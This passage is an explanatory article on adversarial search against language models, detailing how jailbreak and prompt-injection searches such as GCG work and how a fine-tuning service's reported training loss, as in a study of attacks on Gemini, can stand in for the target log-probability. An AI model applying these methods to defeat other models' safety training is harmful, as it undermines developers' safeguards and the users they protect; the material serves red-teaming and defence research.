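# Training loss as a surrogate objective in adversarial search against language models

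## How a search for adversarial text works and what it minimises

An adversarial search against a language model changes an input text in small steps until the model gives an answer that the searcher chose in advance. At each step, the searcher needs a score to judge whether the last change helped. The natural choice is the probability that the model assigns to the chosen answer, but the companies that run the largest models often do not reveal it. The searcher may then use a surrogate, a score that stands in for that probability, such as the training loss, which is the error that a training procedure reports for each example it processes.

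Most people who publish on these searches work in security research. They want to find a model's weak points before attackers do, a practice known as red-teaming. They usually search for jailbreaks, which are inputs that draw out a response the developer trained the model to refuse, and prompt injections, where text from an untrusted web page or e-mail diverts a model from its user's task. In *TROPT*, an open-source collection of search methods, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) add that the searches can be used to audit what a model has memorised, study its internal workings and recover the prompt behind a generated image. They also warn that testing a defence with outdated searches risks a false sense of security, because a better search may still defeat it.

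### The probability of an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. In a four-token example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the logits after "So long and thanks for" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, however unsuitable the token is, and the search depends on this.

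The answer that the searcher wants is the target string. It need not be sinister. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, a study of attacks on Google's Gemini models, ran one of their checks on the question of what breed Scooby Doo is, with "Great Dane" as the answer. Suppose that this answer is two tokens long, that the model gives "Great" a probability of 0.8, and that it gives "Dane" a probability of 0.9 once "Great" is in place. (The figures are invented.) The probability of the whole string is the product, 0.72. In general, for an input $x$ and a target string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

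$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

Products of this kind shrink fast. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and longer strings soon fall below what a computer can store as an ordinary number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which avoids the trouble. The logarithm of the string's probability is the target logprob, and its negative is the exact loss:

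$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, "Great" contributes 0.223 and "Dane" 0.105, so the exact loss for "Great Dane" is 0.328, or 0.164 per token on average. The search aims for a lower loss, which would reach zero if the model assigned the answer a probability of 1.

Papers differ on the sign of the objective. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) states the problem as maximising the log-probability, while *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence, has the attacker minimise the negative log-probability, which is equivalent. Labunets and colleagues include the minus sign in their definition of "Logprobs" and then minimise the negative of that quantity. Taken literally, this would find the text least likely to produce the answer, but their explanation makes it clear that they mean the opposite.

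### Why a training loss looks like the right number

Developers train language models by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of the distance between the model's predicted distribution $\hat{y}$ and the correct one $y$. At a single position it is

$$-\sum_{w \in V} y[w] \log \hat{y}[w],$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. In language modelling the correct distribution puts 1 on the token that really comes next and 0 on all the others. Every term but one therefore vanishes, and what remains, as Jurafsky and Martin show, is minus the log-probability of the correct token. For the first token of "Great Dane" that is 0.223.

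The second token works the same way because training uses teacher forcing, which means the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. The loss on "Dane" is therefore conditioned on "Great", as in the product rule, and comes to 0.105. Cross-entropy summed over the answer equals the exact loss, term for term.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, while keeping the text fixed. An adversarial search differs only in that it adjusts the text and keeps the weights fixed. Someone who can submit a question and answer as a training example, and read the loss while the model is still essentially unchanged, therefore gets a number computed from the same quantities as the exact loss.

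The search objective and the training loss are built from the same per-token terms, but their values can differ. Training procedures commonly average over tokens, which would turn 0.328 into 0.164. This doesn't change how the search ranks versions of the input if they all have the same target string, because every score is halved. A more important difference is that a training loss may include the input tokens as well as the answer tokens. The search keeps changing the input, so the input's contribution to the loss can change too.

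### The greedy loop

Ben-Tov and Sharif define the general problem as finding a short string that minimises a chosen loss when placed at a fixed position in one or more inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings, too many to list. The search also cannot move smoothly from one string to another, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens.

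Most methods use some version of greedy search. The search starts from some text and generates a batch of slightly different candidates, typically with one token changed in each. It scores every candidate, keeps the one with the best score, and starts the next round from there. It stops when the model outputs the target string or the budget runs out. If the Scooby Doo question had a loss of 0.328 and three candidates had exact losses of 0.410, 0.335 and 0.290, the search would keep the candidate at 0.290 and generate the next batch from it.

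A greedy search, in the usual computer science sense, takes the best option available at each step, even if another choice would lead to a better result later. It can get stuck where no single change lowers the loss. The advantage is that it needs the loss only to identify the best candidate in each batch. The winner here was chosen because its loss of 0.290 was the lowest in the batch, and the search makes no other use of that number.

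With twenty positions and 100,000 possible tokens, there are about two million single-token changes to choose from in each round. That is far too many to score, so a search has to try a small sample. It can draw the sample at random or use a faster, rougher method to pick out promising changes.

### What the searcher can see

How a search obtains its scores and hints depends on its access to the model. Labunets and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the searcher has the weights and can compute anything, including gradients. Grey-box access provides scores such as log-probabilities but no weights. Black-box access provides only the model's output text. Ben-Tov and Sharif use "black-box" differently, for methods that use loss values but not gradients, which Labunets and colleagues would call grey-box.

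The middle level of access, where an API returns log-probabilities, is common but not available everywhere. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned log-probabilities on request, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each position. Providers have ordinary reasons to offer them. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists confidence estimation, ranking and evaluation among their uses, and Chauvin and colleagues use them to detect when a provider has changed a model without announcing it.

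Such an interface still doesn't give the exact loss. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out that services return log-probabilities only along the sequence the model generated, not for arbitrary strings. If the model answers "Labrador", the list for the first position may include "Great", but the service doesn't return the probability that "Dane" would have followed it. The returned values also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the values fluctuate around their averages, which they attribute to other requests in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software.

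Partial scores still help an attacker. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports that attacks on models that read images succeeded substantially more often when log-probabilities were available.

### Value and gradient

White-box access gives a search both the loss for each candidate text and the gradient of that loss. The search uses the loss to compare candidates and the gradient to help decide which ones to try.

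A token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss varies smoothly with those numbers even though the tokens themselves are discrete. The gradient $g$ records how steeply the loss rises or falls as each number changes. For a swap of one token, with embedding $e_{\text{old}}$, for another, with embedding $e_{\text{new}}$, it gives the estimate

$$L_{\text{new}} \approx L_{\text{old}} + g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

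One gradient computation gives such an estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position, all two million swaps in the example above, without running the model on any of them. The estimate can be badly wrong, because it is a straight-line extrapolation and replacing a token is a jump, often a long one. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses the gradient to propose swaps and the exact loss to choose among them.

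A remote service can return the objective's value without its gradient. Labunets and colleagues studied Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini, which trained an existing model further on a customer's own examples. The service returned a training loss for each step so that developers could follow their progress, but it did not return gradients.

Ben-Tov and Sharif provide a fairly direct comparison of searches with and without gradients. They ran 14 methods on four open models with the same limit on computation and ranked them by the lowest loss each one reached. PAL, a gradient-based method, had an average rank of about 3. GCG, which also uses gradients, averaged about 4.5, and RAL, a version of PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, averaged about 5. A gap of 1.48 places was needed for statistical significance, so the gradient did improve PAL, but RAL did not differ significantly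 from GCG. Every method could read the model's full output scores. The result therefore suggests that a search can work with accurate loss values alone, but it doesn't show what happens when the values are rough.

### From a judge's verdict to a gradient

An attacker's final goal is a successful attack rather than any particular value of these numbers. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defines success as a function that returns 1 if the model's response is objectionable and 0 if it is not. The judge may be a person, a second language model, a trained classifier or a simple check for the target string. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that receive a 1. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *REPRO* (2026) counts an attack on a task as successful if it works under any one of three system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message),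 which can only raise the rate compared with counting each system prompt separately.

A score of 0 or 1 is a poor guide for a greedy search because nearly every early candidate scores 0, which leaves the search no basis for choosing among them. The exact loss avoids this problem because softmax gives every token some probability. A candidate that raises the probability of the target string from one in a billion to one in a million measurably lowers the loss, even if the model's visible answer stays the same. *Snare* describes the loss as a "differentiable proxy" for the attacker's real aim. A low loss does not guarantee that the attack succeeds, since a model can begin with the target string and then refuse.

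When the exact loss is unavailable or takes too much compute to evaluate for every candidate, the search uses a further substitute. Each quantity in the table can replace the one above it.

| Quantity | In the "Great Dane" example | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judged success | 1 if the judge accepts the answer, otherwise 0 | The model's text and a judge |
| Target logprob | −0.328 | Scores for a string of the searcher's choosing |
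| Reported training loss | A number related to 0.328, perhaps with other terms added | A training service that reports it |
| Gradient estimate | A predicted change in the loss for a swap not yet tried | The weights of the attacked model, or of another model |

The order reflects distance from the goal, and not every search goes through each step. A searcher who holds the weights doesn't need a reported training loss and can take the gradient of the target logprob directly. A searcher attacking a remote model can take a gradient only from another model, and then relies on the two models responding alike and on the linear estimate being accurate. Labunets and colleagues used no gradients. They guided their search by the reported training loss and gave their results as attack success rates, so two substitutions separate the number that the search minimised from the outcome that they counted.

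## What it takes for one score to stand in for another

How closely a surrogate $S$ must match the exact loss $L$ depends on how the search uses it. A greedy search uses $S$ only to pick the lowest-scoring candidate in each batch, so it can follow the same path as it would with $L$ even if $S$ differs from $L$ on every candidate.

### Grades of agreement

Two scores can agree on a set of candidates in several ways, listed here roughly from the strictest to the loosest.

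| Agreement | Condition | What a searcher can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Equal values | $S = L$ for every candidate | Everything |
| Equal up to a constant | $S = L + c$, with the same $c$ throughout | The order and the differences, but not the level |
| Same order | $S$ ranks any two candidates as $L$ does, ties included | The right winner in any batch from the set |
| Same winner | The candidate with the lowest $S$ has the lowest $L$ | The right choice from the full set only |
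| Error within a bound | $S - L$ varies by at most $R$ across the set | A choice whose exact loss is within $R$ of the lowest |
| Positive correlation | $S$ tends to rise with $L$ | Nothing about any particular choice |

Each of the first three conditions implies the next, but the implications stop there. A constant offset is a bounded error with $R = 0$. In general, a bounded error neither implies nor follows from having the same winner. If $R$ exceeds the spread of the exact losses, a bounded error doesn't even imply a positive correlation.

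A surrogate can agree with the true objective on the best possible text and still be of little use to a search. It might misrank the texts in every batch that doesn't contain that one, and a search spends nearly all its time on such batches.

### Order is enough for a greedy search

Suppose that $S$ and $L$ put all candidates in the same order, and that we run one greedy search with each score, from the same starting text and with the same random draws. Both searches generate the same first batch and keep the same candidate from it, so they begin the second round from the same text. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the two searches visit identical texts, even if one of them never used a correct loss value.

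Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, prove in general that two scores give identical comparisons exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Any method that uses only comparisons then behaves the same on both, apart from its own randomness. When $L$ and $S$ give identical comparisons, the function maps each value of $L$ that occurs to the $S$ of any candidate with that loss. Candidates that tie on $L$ also tie on $S$, so it doesn't matter which candidate is used, and a lower $L$ always comes with a lower $S$, so the function is strictly increasing. Their setting is points in space, but this argument uses only order, so it also applies to texts.

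The probability of the target string can stand in for the loss. The three Scooby Doo candidates have exact losses of 0.410, 0.335 and 0.290, which give "Great Dane" probabilities of about 0.66, 0.72 and 0.75, so maximising the probability selects the same text as minimising the loss. Cubing the loss would not change the selection either. *LM-CMA* (2015) mentions this case for its own comparison-based method.

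GCG follows the same search path on a transformed loss if the transformation is smooth and has a positive slope. By the chain rule, the gradient of the transformed loss is the original gradient multiplied by a positive number, so it ranks the possible swaps at a given text in the same order. GCG then compares the losses of the candidate texts, and the transformation preserves their order too.

Ranking candidates in the same order as the original score is not enough if the search also uses the size of the difference between scores. Some methods, for example, accept a change only if it lowers the objective by a set amount. Scheinberg and Xiong note that direct-search methods, which try points around the current one, need such a rule for their reasonable efficiency guarantees, and that versions that only compare scores have much weaker guarantees.

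Averaging noisy scores can make the winner depend on the scale used, even if changing the scale preserves the order of any two readings. For example, if lower scores are better and three readings for one candidate are 1, 4 and 16, and three for another are 4, 9 and 5, the averages are 7 and 6, so the second candidate wins. Taking square roots first changes the averages to 2.33 and 2.41, so the first wins. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (2024) proposes comparing the readings pair by pair and averaging the signs of the differences. The first candidate then wins two comparisons to one, with or without the square roots.

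Rounding also matters because it creates ties. A surrogate equal to $L/1000$ ranks candidates in the same order as $L$, but a service that reported it to three decimal places would return 0.000 for all three Scooby Doo candidates.

Methods that adjust weights by following a gradient depend far more on differences between scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and training adjusts the language model to raise the expected score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. The time needed for a fixed gain grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores.

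Training a language model with a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly can be slower than training it with a very inaccurate one, if the accurate model's scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. Close scores would not slow a search that only compares them, as long as they had enough decimal places to tell them apart.

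### A common offset and a varying one

Let $K = S - L$ be the offset, the amount by which the surrogate $S$ exceeds the exact loss $L$ for a given candidate. The next table shows the exact losses of five invented candidates for the Scooby Doo question, with an offset added in two ways.

| Candidate | Exact loss | Exact loss plus 5 | Varying offset | Exact loss plus varying offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
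| A | 0.290 | 5.290 | 5.14 | 5.430 |
| B | 0.335 | 5.335 | 5.08 | 5.415 |
| C | 0.410 | 5.410 | 5.00 | 5.410 |
| D | 0.520 | 5.520 | 5.02 | 5.540 |
| E | 0.610 | 5.610 | 5.15 | 5.760 |

Adding 5 to every loss makes the numbers about ten to twenty times too large, but the search still keeps A. The varying offset stays within 0.15 of a constant level, yet it reverses the order of the top three, so the search keeps C. A searcher who saw only the last column could not detect the error.

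If a training loss also counts the input tokens, its offset varies with the input. Replacing an ordinary word with a rare one makes the input less probable and raises that part of the loss, regardless of how the change affects the answer. Labunets and colleagues found that the offset of Gemini's reported loss changed with the input.

### How much a varying offset can cost

The harm from a varying offset has a simple limit. Let the values of $K$ on a set of texts span at most $R$, so that no two of them differ by more. Let $\hat{x}$ be the text in the set with the lowest $S$, and $x^*$ the text with the lowest $L$. Since $\hat{x}$ minimises $S$,

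$$L(\hat{x}) + K(\hat{x}) \le L(x^*) + K(x^*),$$

and rearranging gives

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x^*) \le K(x^*) - K(\hat{x}) \le R.$$

The text that minimises the surrogate therefore has an exact loss within $R$ of the minimum. In the table, the offset ranges from 5.00 to 5.15, so $R$ is 0.15. Choosing C instead of A raises the exact loss by 0.120.

No smaller limit holds in general. If the best text has an offset of $R$ and another has an offset of 0, the

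 other text scores better on $S$ whenever its exact loss is worse by less than $R$. The same argument, applied to two texts at a time, shows that $S$ correctly orders any pair whose exact losses differ by more than $R$. The exact losses of A and D differ by 0.230, so offsets spanning 0.15 could not have reversed their order. If the best candidate's exact loss is lower than all the others by more than $R$, the surrogate always ranks it first.

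The bound doesn't identify the minimiser $x^*$. The chosen text may share no tokens with $x^*$, and a great many texts may have losses within $R$ of the minimum. This matters little to an attacker, because any text with a low enough loss will do. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know the lowest loss that any text can reach, since even a complete search of the surrogate would determine that loss only to within $R$.

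The bound also compares the chosen text with the best one available, not with the text the search started from. If the starting text has an exact loss of 0.328, A is the only one of the five that improves on it, and moving to C raises the loss. If the search scores the starting text along with the candidates, the round can raise the exact loss by at most $R$.

Whether a given $R$ is small depends on the candidates. The five exact losses span 0.320, so an $R$ of 0.15 still rules out D and E, but an $R$ of 0.5 would rule out none of the five.

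### A guarantee about the optimum

Statisticians have a well-developed theory of surrogates, but most of it concerns what happens once the surrogate has reached its minimum. The standard reference, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006), covers classifiers that compute a number for each example and use its sign to choose between two classes. The true error is the share of examples for which the sign is wrong. Minimising it directly is intractable for many kinds of classifier, so training minimises a more convenient surrogate.

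One such function is the hinge loss. The margin is the classifier's number multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the number has the right sign. The hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin exceeds 1.

Bartlett and colleagues ask when minimising a function of this kind also minimises the true error. For a given input, let $\eta$ be the probability that the correct label is +1. Let $H(\eta)$ be the lowest expected surrogate loss that any output can achieve there, and $H^-(\eta)$ the lowest that an output can achieve if it has the wrong sign or is zero. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if

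$$H^-(\eta) > H(\eta) \quad \text{for every } \eta \neq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Choosing the less probable label must always keep the expected surrogate loss above its minimum. They prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee that whenever a sequence of classifiers brings the surrogate loss down to its optimum, the true error also falls to its optimum. A convex surrogate meets the condition if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and slopes downwards there.

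The hinge loss passes, but a sensible-looking function can fail. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a strictly convex, decreasing loss. It equals $e^{-2\alpha}$ for margins $\alpha$ up to zero and $e^{-\alpha}$ above it, so it has a kink at zero. If the label is +1 with probability 0.4, the classifier should output a negative number, but the expected loss is lowest at exactly zero, where the classifier makes no decision.

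Calibrated losses differ in how closely they must be minimized to guarantee a near-optimal error rate. If a classifier's expected hinge loss is within 0.1 of its optimum, its true error is within 0.1 of the lowest possible. To guarantee the same with the exponential loss $e^{-\alpha}$, the expected loss must be within about 0.005 of its optimum.

None of this ensures that a step which lowers the surrogate also lowers the true error. Suppose a classifier has a margin of 0.1 on nine examples and −5 on a tenth. It makes one mistake, and its average hinge loss is 1.41. If a training step raises the worst margin to −1 but lowers two of the others to −0.1, the average hinge loss falls to 1.05 and the number of mistakes rises to three. The hinge loss is still calibrated, because calibration only guarantees a minimal true error once the surrogate has been fully minimized.

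A greedy search over texts almost never reaches the surrogate's minimum, because it stops as soon as it succeeds or runs out of budget. A surrogate with the wrong minimum can therefore work well if its errors occur among texts that the search never reaches. But it must rank the candidates in each round reasonably accurately, and a guarantee about the optimum doesn't ensure that.

### Local and global agreement

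A surrogate can agree well with the exact loss over a wide range of texts and still be useless for ranking a batch of one-token variants.

Suppose a service reports the loss rounded to the nearest whole number. Three unrelated questions with losses of 0.3, 6.2 and 14.1 would receive scores of 0, 6 and 14, which agree closely with the losses. But the one-token variants of the first question, with losses between 0.290 and 0.410, would all receive a score of 0, so a search could not use the score to choose among them.

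A service might report the exact loss plus a fixed amount for each question: 30 for the first, 15 for the second and nothing for the third. The scores would then be 30.3, 21.2 and 14.1, which reverses the order of the questions. But the offset is the same for every variant of a given question, so a search on that question takes the same path as it would with the exact loss.

A correlation over unrelated prompts, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether a surrogate can guide a search. Labunets and colleagues tested agreement between the two scores with an R-squared over ten unrelated questions and a ranking test on variants of a single question.

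*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the gap in a related setting. A language model judge scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the scores were compared with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Using the judge to pick an answer captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

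Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference ratings. Some prompts had low scores in both sets, whichever answer was scored. This raised the overall correlation but didn't help anyone choose between answers to the same prompt.

The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores and gave tied scores to two-thirds of the pairs it had to separate. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on the same 7,000 pairs, 500 of which were deliberately easy and inflated the figures. The coarse scale had evidently hidden much of the local information. The study is a single-author preprint about choosing answers rather than inputs. Its candidates were whole answers, mostly from different models or system prompts, so one-token variants may well be harder to separate.

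Researchers in automatic summarisation met this problem earlier. ROUGE scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference text. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) estimated ROUGE's correlation with human judgement using only pairs of systems with small differences in score. Their best estimate was close to zero. Narrowing the comparison does not always weaken the correlation. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found that, among the top few systems, correlations fell and even turned negative on two datasets but rose for several metrics on another.

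Local agreement can also change during a search. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the losses of GPT-2 with those of a larger model within batches of one-token variants. The agreement score averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.11 across batches.

The average of 0.45 is hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues call the score Spearman's rank correlation, but their printed formula has a 3 where Spearman's has a 6. If they used the standard formula, the rank correlation is 0.45, but if they used the printed one, it is about −0.10, slightly worse than chance. In either case, the score varies substantially between batches, so one measurement at the start of a search may not hold later.

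### What the common measures miss

Even within one batch, the usual measures of agreement capture different things. R-squared is the share of the variation in one score that a linear function of the other explains. A curved relationship lowers it even when both scores put the candidates in the same order. For ten candidates with losses from 1 to 10, the R-squared between $L$ and $e^L$ is only 0.51. R-squared can also make a surrogate look better than it is. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes, citing earlier work, that a few outliers can inflate Pearson's correlation, whose square is R-squared, and that the share of pairs in the right order is an alternative.

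Rank correlation is unaffected by curvature, but it gives mistakes at the bottom of the list the same weight as mistakes at the top. With five candidates, swapping the best two leaves Spearman's correlation at 0.9, even though the search now picks the wrong one. Reversing the other four instead lowers the correlation to 0, although the search still picks the best candidate.

The rate at which the surrogate picks the best candidate measures the choice directly, but it treats a near miss the same as a large error. Regret, the exact loss of the chosen candidate minus the lowest exact loss in the batch, measures the size of the error. But regret is small whenever the candidates have nearly equal losses, even if the surrogate chooses at random. Landesberg's recovery corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the surrogate achieves.

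The measures give very different results for the surrogate with the varying offset. The last column adds a sixth candidate, F, with an exact loss of 9 and an offset of 5.05.

| Measure | A to E | A to F |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.79 | above 0.999 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Picks the winner | no | no |
| Regret | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Recovery | 16% | 92% |

The search keeps C with or without F, so adding F does not improve its position. R-squared, rank correlation and recovery all improve anyway, because the surrogate avoids F, as almost any score would. A batch of random token changes may contain several candidates like F, so a researcher who reports one of these three measures should also report the regret.

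## How closely a reported training loss follows the target logprob

Labunets and colleagues guided their search with a training loss whose formula Google had not published. Their case for using it comes down to four steps:

1. Training has barely moved the weights, so the loss describes the unmodified model.
2. The loss counts the tokens of the target string.
3. Whatever else the loss counts varies little between candidates.
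4. The loss therefore ranks candidates roughly as the target logprob does.

The experiments on Gemini give good evidence that the model was unmodified and that the loss included the target string. The ranking also depends on the rest of the loss staying nearly constant while a search changes the input, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### A model that has hardly changed

Training normally computes the loss on an example before using it to adjust the weights, so the first loss in a training job comes from the original model, however large the adjustment that follows. Later losses are less reliable as measurements of the original model, because by then the model has learned from earlier examples. In ordinary use, that learning can change the loss a lot. In *Fine-tuning gemini-1.5-flash*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Al_Shayda reported a loss that fell from about 229 to 65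 while the model trained on 350 question-and-answer pairs.

A searcher needs training jobs that barely change the model. To test whether Gemini's service allowed this, Labunets and colleagues submitted the same examples many times and varied how far each job could move the weights, always keeping the movement very small. The reported losses were identical to the last digit. If the weights had moved enough to matter, the losses should have varied with the amount of movement allowed.

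When a job contained several copies of one example, every copy received the same loss, whereas a model that was learning would have scored the later copies differently. This is evidence that the service did not ignore such small values and substitute its own. The agreement in losses across jobs does not rule out a substitution, because the losses would have agreed even if the model was learning at a normal pace.

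The loss must come from the same model that the searcher wants to attack. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a separately named version for tuning, and a provider could in principle tune one version and serve another.

### What a training loss can count

Google defined the reported number as the mean loss of the training examples in a step. This definition does not specify which tokens count towards each example's loss. Labunets and colleagues considered three possibilities: cross-entropy over the answer alone, cross-entropy over both the input and the answer, and a custom loss, such as one that compares the model's predictions with another model's.

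One formula covers the first two. Suppose that training gives every target token a weight of 1 and every input token a weight of $v$. For an input $x$ of $n$ tokens and a target string of $m$ tokens, the training loss is

$$S(x) = -v \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The second sum is the exact loss $L(x)$. The first sum doesn't involve the answer at all. By the product rule it equals the log-probability of the whole input, so

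$$S(x) = K(x) + L(x), \qquad K(x) = -v \log P(x).$$

With $v = 0$, the offset vanishes and the training loss equals the exact loss. This choice is common. *Aegis* (2025), a paper on errors in multi-agent AI systems, uses it so that training does not penalise the model for the input tokens. With $v = 1$, the loss weights input and target tokens equally. Intermediate weights also exist. The *CreateFineTune class* page on pub.dev, a third-party description of an older OpenAI fine-tuning interface, lists a setting for the weight of the loss on prompt tokens.

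*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) writes many fine-tuning objectives as a negative log-probability with a separate weight on each target token. Standard training sets all these weights to 1. If a custom loss makes the weights depend on the model's own predictions, it may no longer rank inputs by the probability of the answer.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe of this kind for a 744-billion-parameter model. The recipe multiplies each token's negative log-probability by the token's own probability $p$, so that training concentrates on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports on models trained with ordinary cross-entropy and with a loss of $-p$ per token, which other groups had proposed to reduce overfitting on long answers. The three losses treat a single token as follows.

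| Probability $p$ of the token | $-\log p$ | $-p$ | $-p \log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.37 | 0.99 | −0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.90 | 0.09 |

The plain-probability loss puts the three rows in the same order as cross-entropy, as it does for any single token, but this doesn't hold for longer strings. Suppose one input gives the two tokens of "Great Dane" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.4. The second input makes the whole answer more than twice as probable (0.20 against 0.09), yet the plain-probability loss is lower for the first (−1.0 against −0.9).

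The self-weighted loss doesn't follow the target logprob even for a single token. It peaks at a probability of about 0.37 and falls towards zero on both sides, so the least probable token in the table has the lowest loss. A search that minimised this loss from a starting probability below the peak could make the answer less likely. The Palmyra recipe also adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, but this would not change how candidates rank, because the penalty is zero for all of them while the weights are unchanged.

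Both works describe ways to train a model and do not concern public tuning services. A service could train with one loss and report another, so a searcher who knows only that a number is a "training loss" can't assume that it rises and falls with the exact loss, and this relationship had to be measured for Gemini.

### Loss and logprob as answers grow

Labunets and colleagues chose three prompts, one asking for a long essay on the benefits of exercise, one for something about elves and fairies, and one for a detailed explanation of transistors. They paired each prompt with Gemini's own response as a training example, then lengthened the response step by step and recorded the training loss each time.

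The researchers compared the reported training loss with an average logprob from Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. Google Cloud defines this figure as the average log-probability of the tokens in a response. Multiplying it by the number of tokens and reversing the sign gives the exact loss.

Both scores grew as the responses got longer. The gap between them stayed nearly constant for a given prompt but differed between prompts.

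The constant gap is much better evidence than the shared growth, which is weak evidence because any two running totals rise together. If Gemini's loss had been an average over tokens, it would not have grown with the total. If it had counted answer tokens at half weight, the gap would have widened with every token. A plain-probability loss would have fallen. The service therefore seems to have counted each answer token once and at full weight for these responses.

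Al_Shayda's figures also suggest that the reported loss is a sum over tokens, although they come from a single user. A model that guessed at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have an average loss of 11.5 per token, so a starting value of 229 makes sense only as a total. Google's word "mean" is also consistent with this if it refers to summing the token losses in each example and then averaging over examples.

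From the three plots, Labunets and colleagues conjectured that

$$\text{TrainingLoss}(Y \mid X) = K(X) + l \cdot \text{AvgLogprobs}(Y \mid X),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the answer and $l$ the answer's length in tokens. They define logprobs with a minus sign, so the last term is the exact loss. Any two scores differ by some offset, and the conjecture says something only because it makes the offset depend on the input and not on the answer.

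A loss that includes the input would have exactly this form, and they suggest this as one explanation of $K(X)$. They also allow for unknown terms and for hidden tokens the service might add to each example. They don't determine which explanation is correct, and argue that a searcher doesn't need to know how $K$ arises.

In one example from their work, they asked the model to repeat the words "quick brown fox" and gave "Quick brown fox" as the training answer. The reported loss was 16.08. If all of it had come from the answer, the model would have given those three words a probability of about one in ten million, which seems too low for a model that had just been asked to repeat them. Most of the loss was probably $K$. A short input would account for it if a few of its tokens added 2 or 3 each, but their work gives no logprob for this example, so the split is a guess.

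A more serious limitation is that the experiment kept each input fixed and varied the answer, while a search does the opposite. The gap was constant only while the input stayed the same. It differed between the three prompts, but those were unrelated, so they cannot show how much the gap would change if a single token of the prompt were different.

The comparison also assumed that the Gemini API, which supplied the losses, and Vertex AI, which supplied the logprobs, ran the same model. The nearly constant gap makes a large mismatch unlikely, because with two different models the gap would tend to widen as the answer grew. A small mismatch is harder to exclude, because it could be invisible on a plot of totals for long answers and still exceed the few hundredths that may separate two candidates in a search. Even a single service can return slightly different logprobs for identical requests,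 as Chauvin and colleagues found with GPT-4.1.

### The fit over ten questions

To test the conjecture, Labunets and colleagues collected Gemini's responses to ten open-ended questions. They cut all ten to the same length, obtained each one's training loss and average logprob, and fitted a straight line to the ten points. They repeated this at other lengths. R-squared rose with length and came close to 1 for long responses. Cutting the responses to a common length was sensible because longer responses would otherwise have had higher values on both measures, and that alone would have produced a good fit.

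They expected this result because of a formula for R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(X_i)^2}{l^2 \cdot \text{Var}(\text{AvgLogprobs})}.$$

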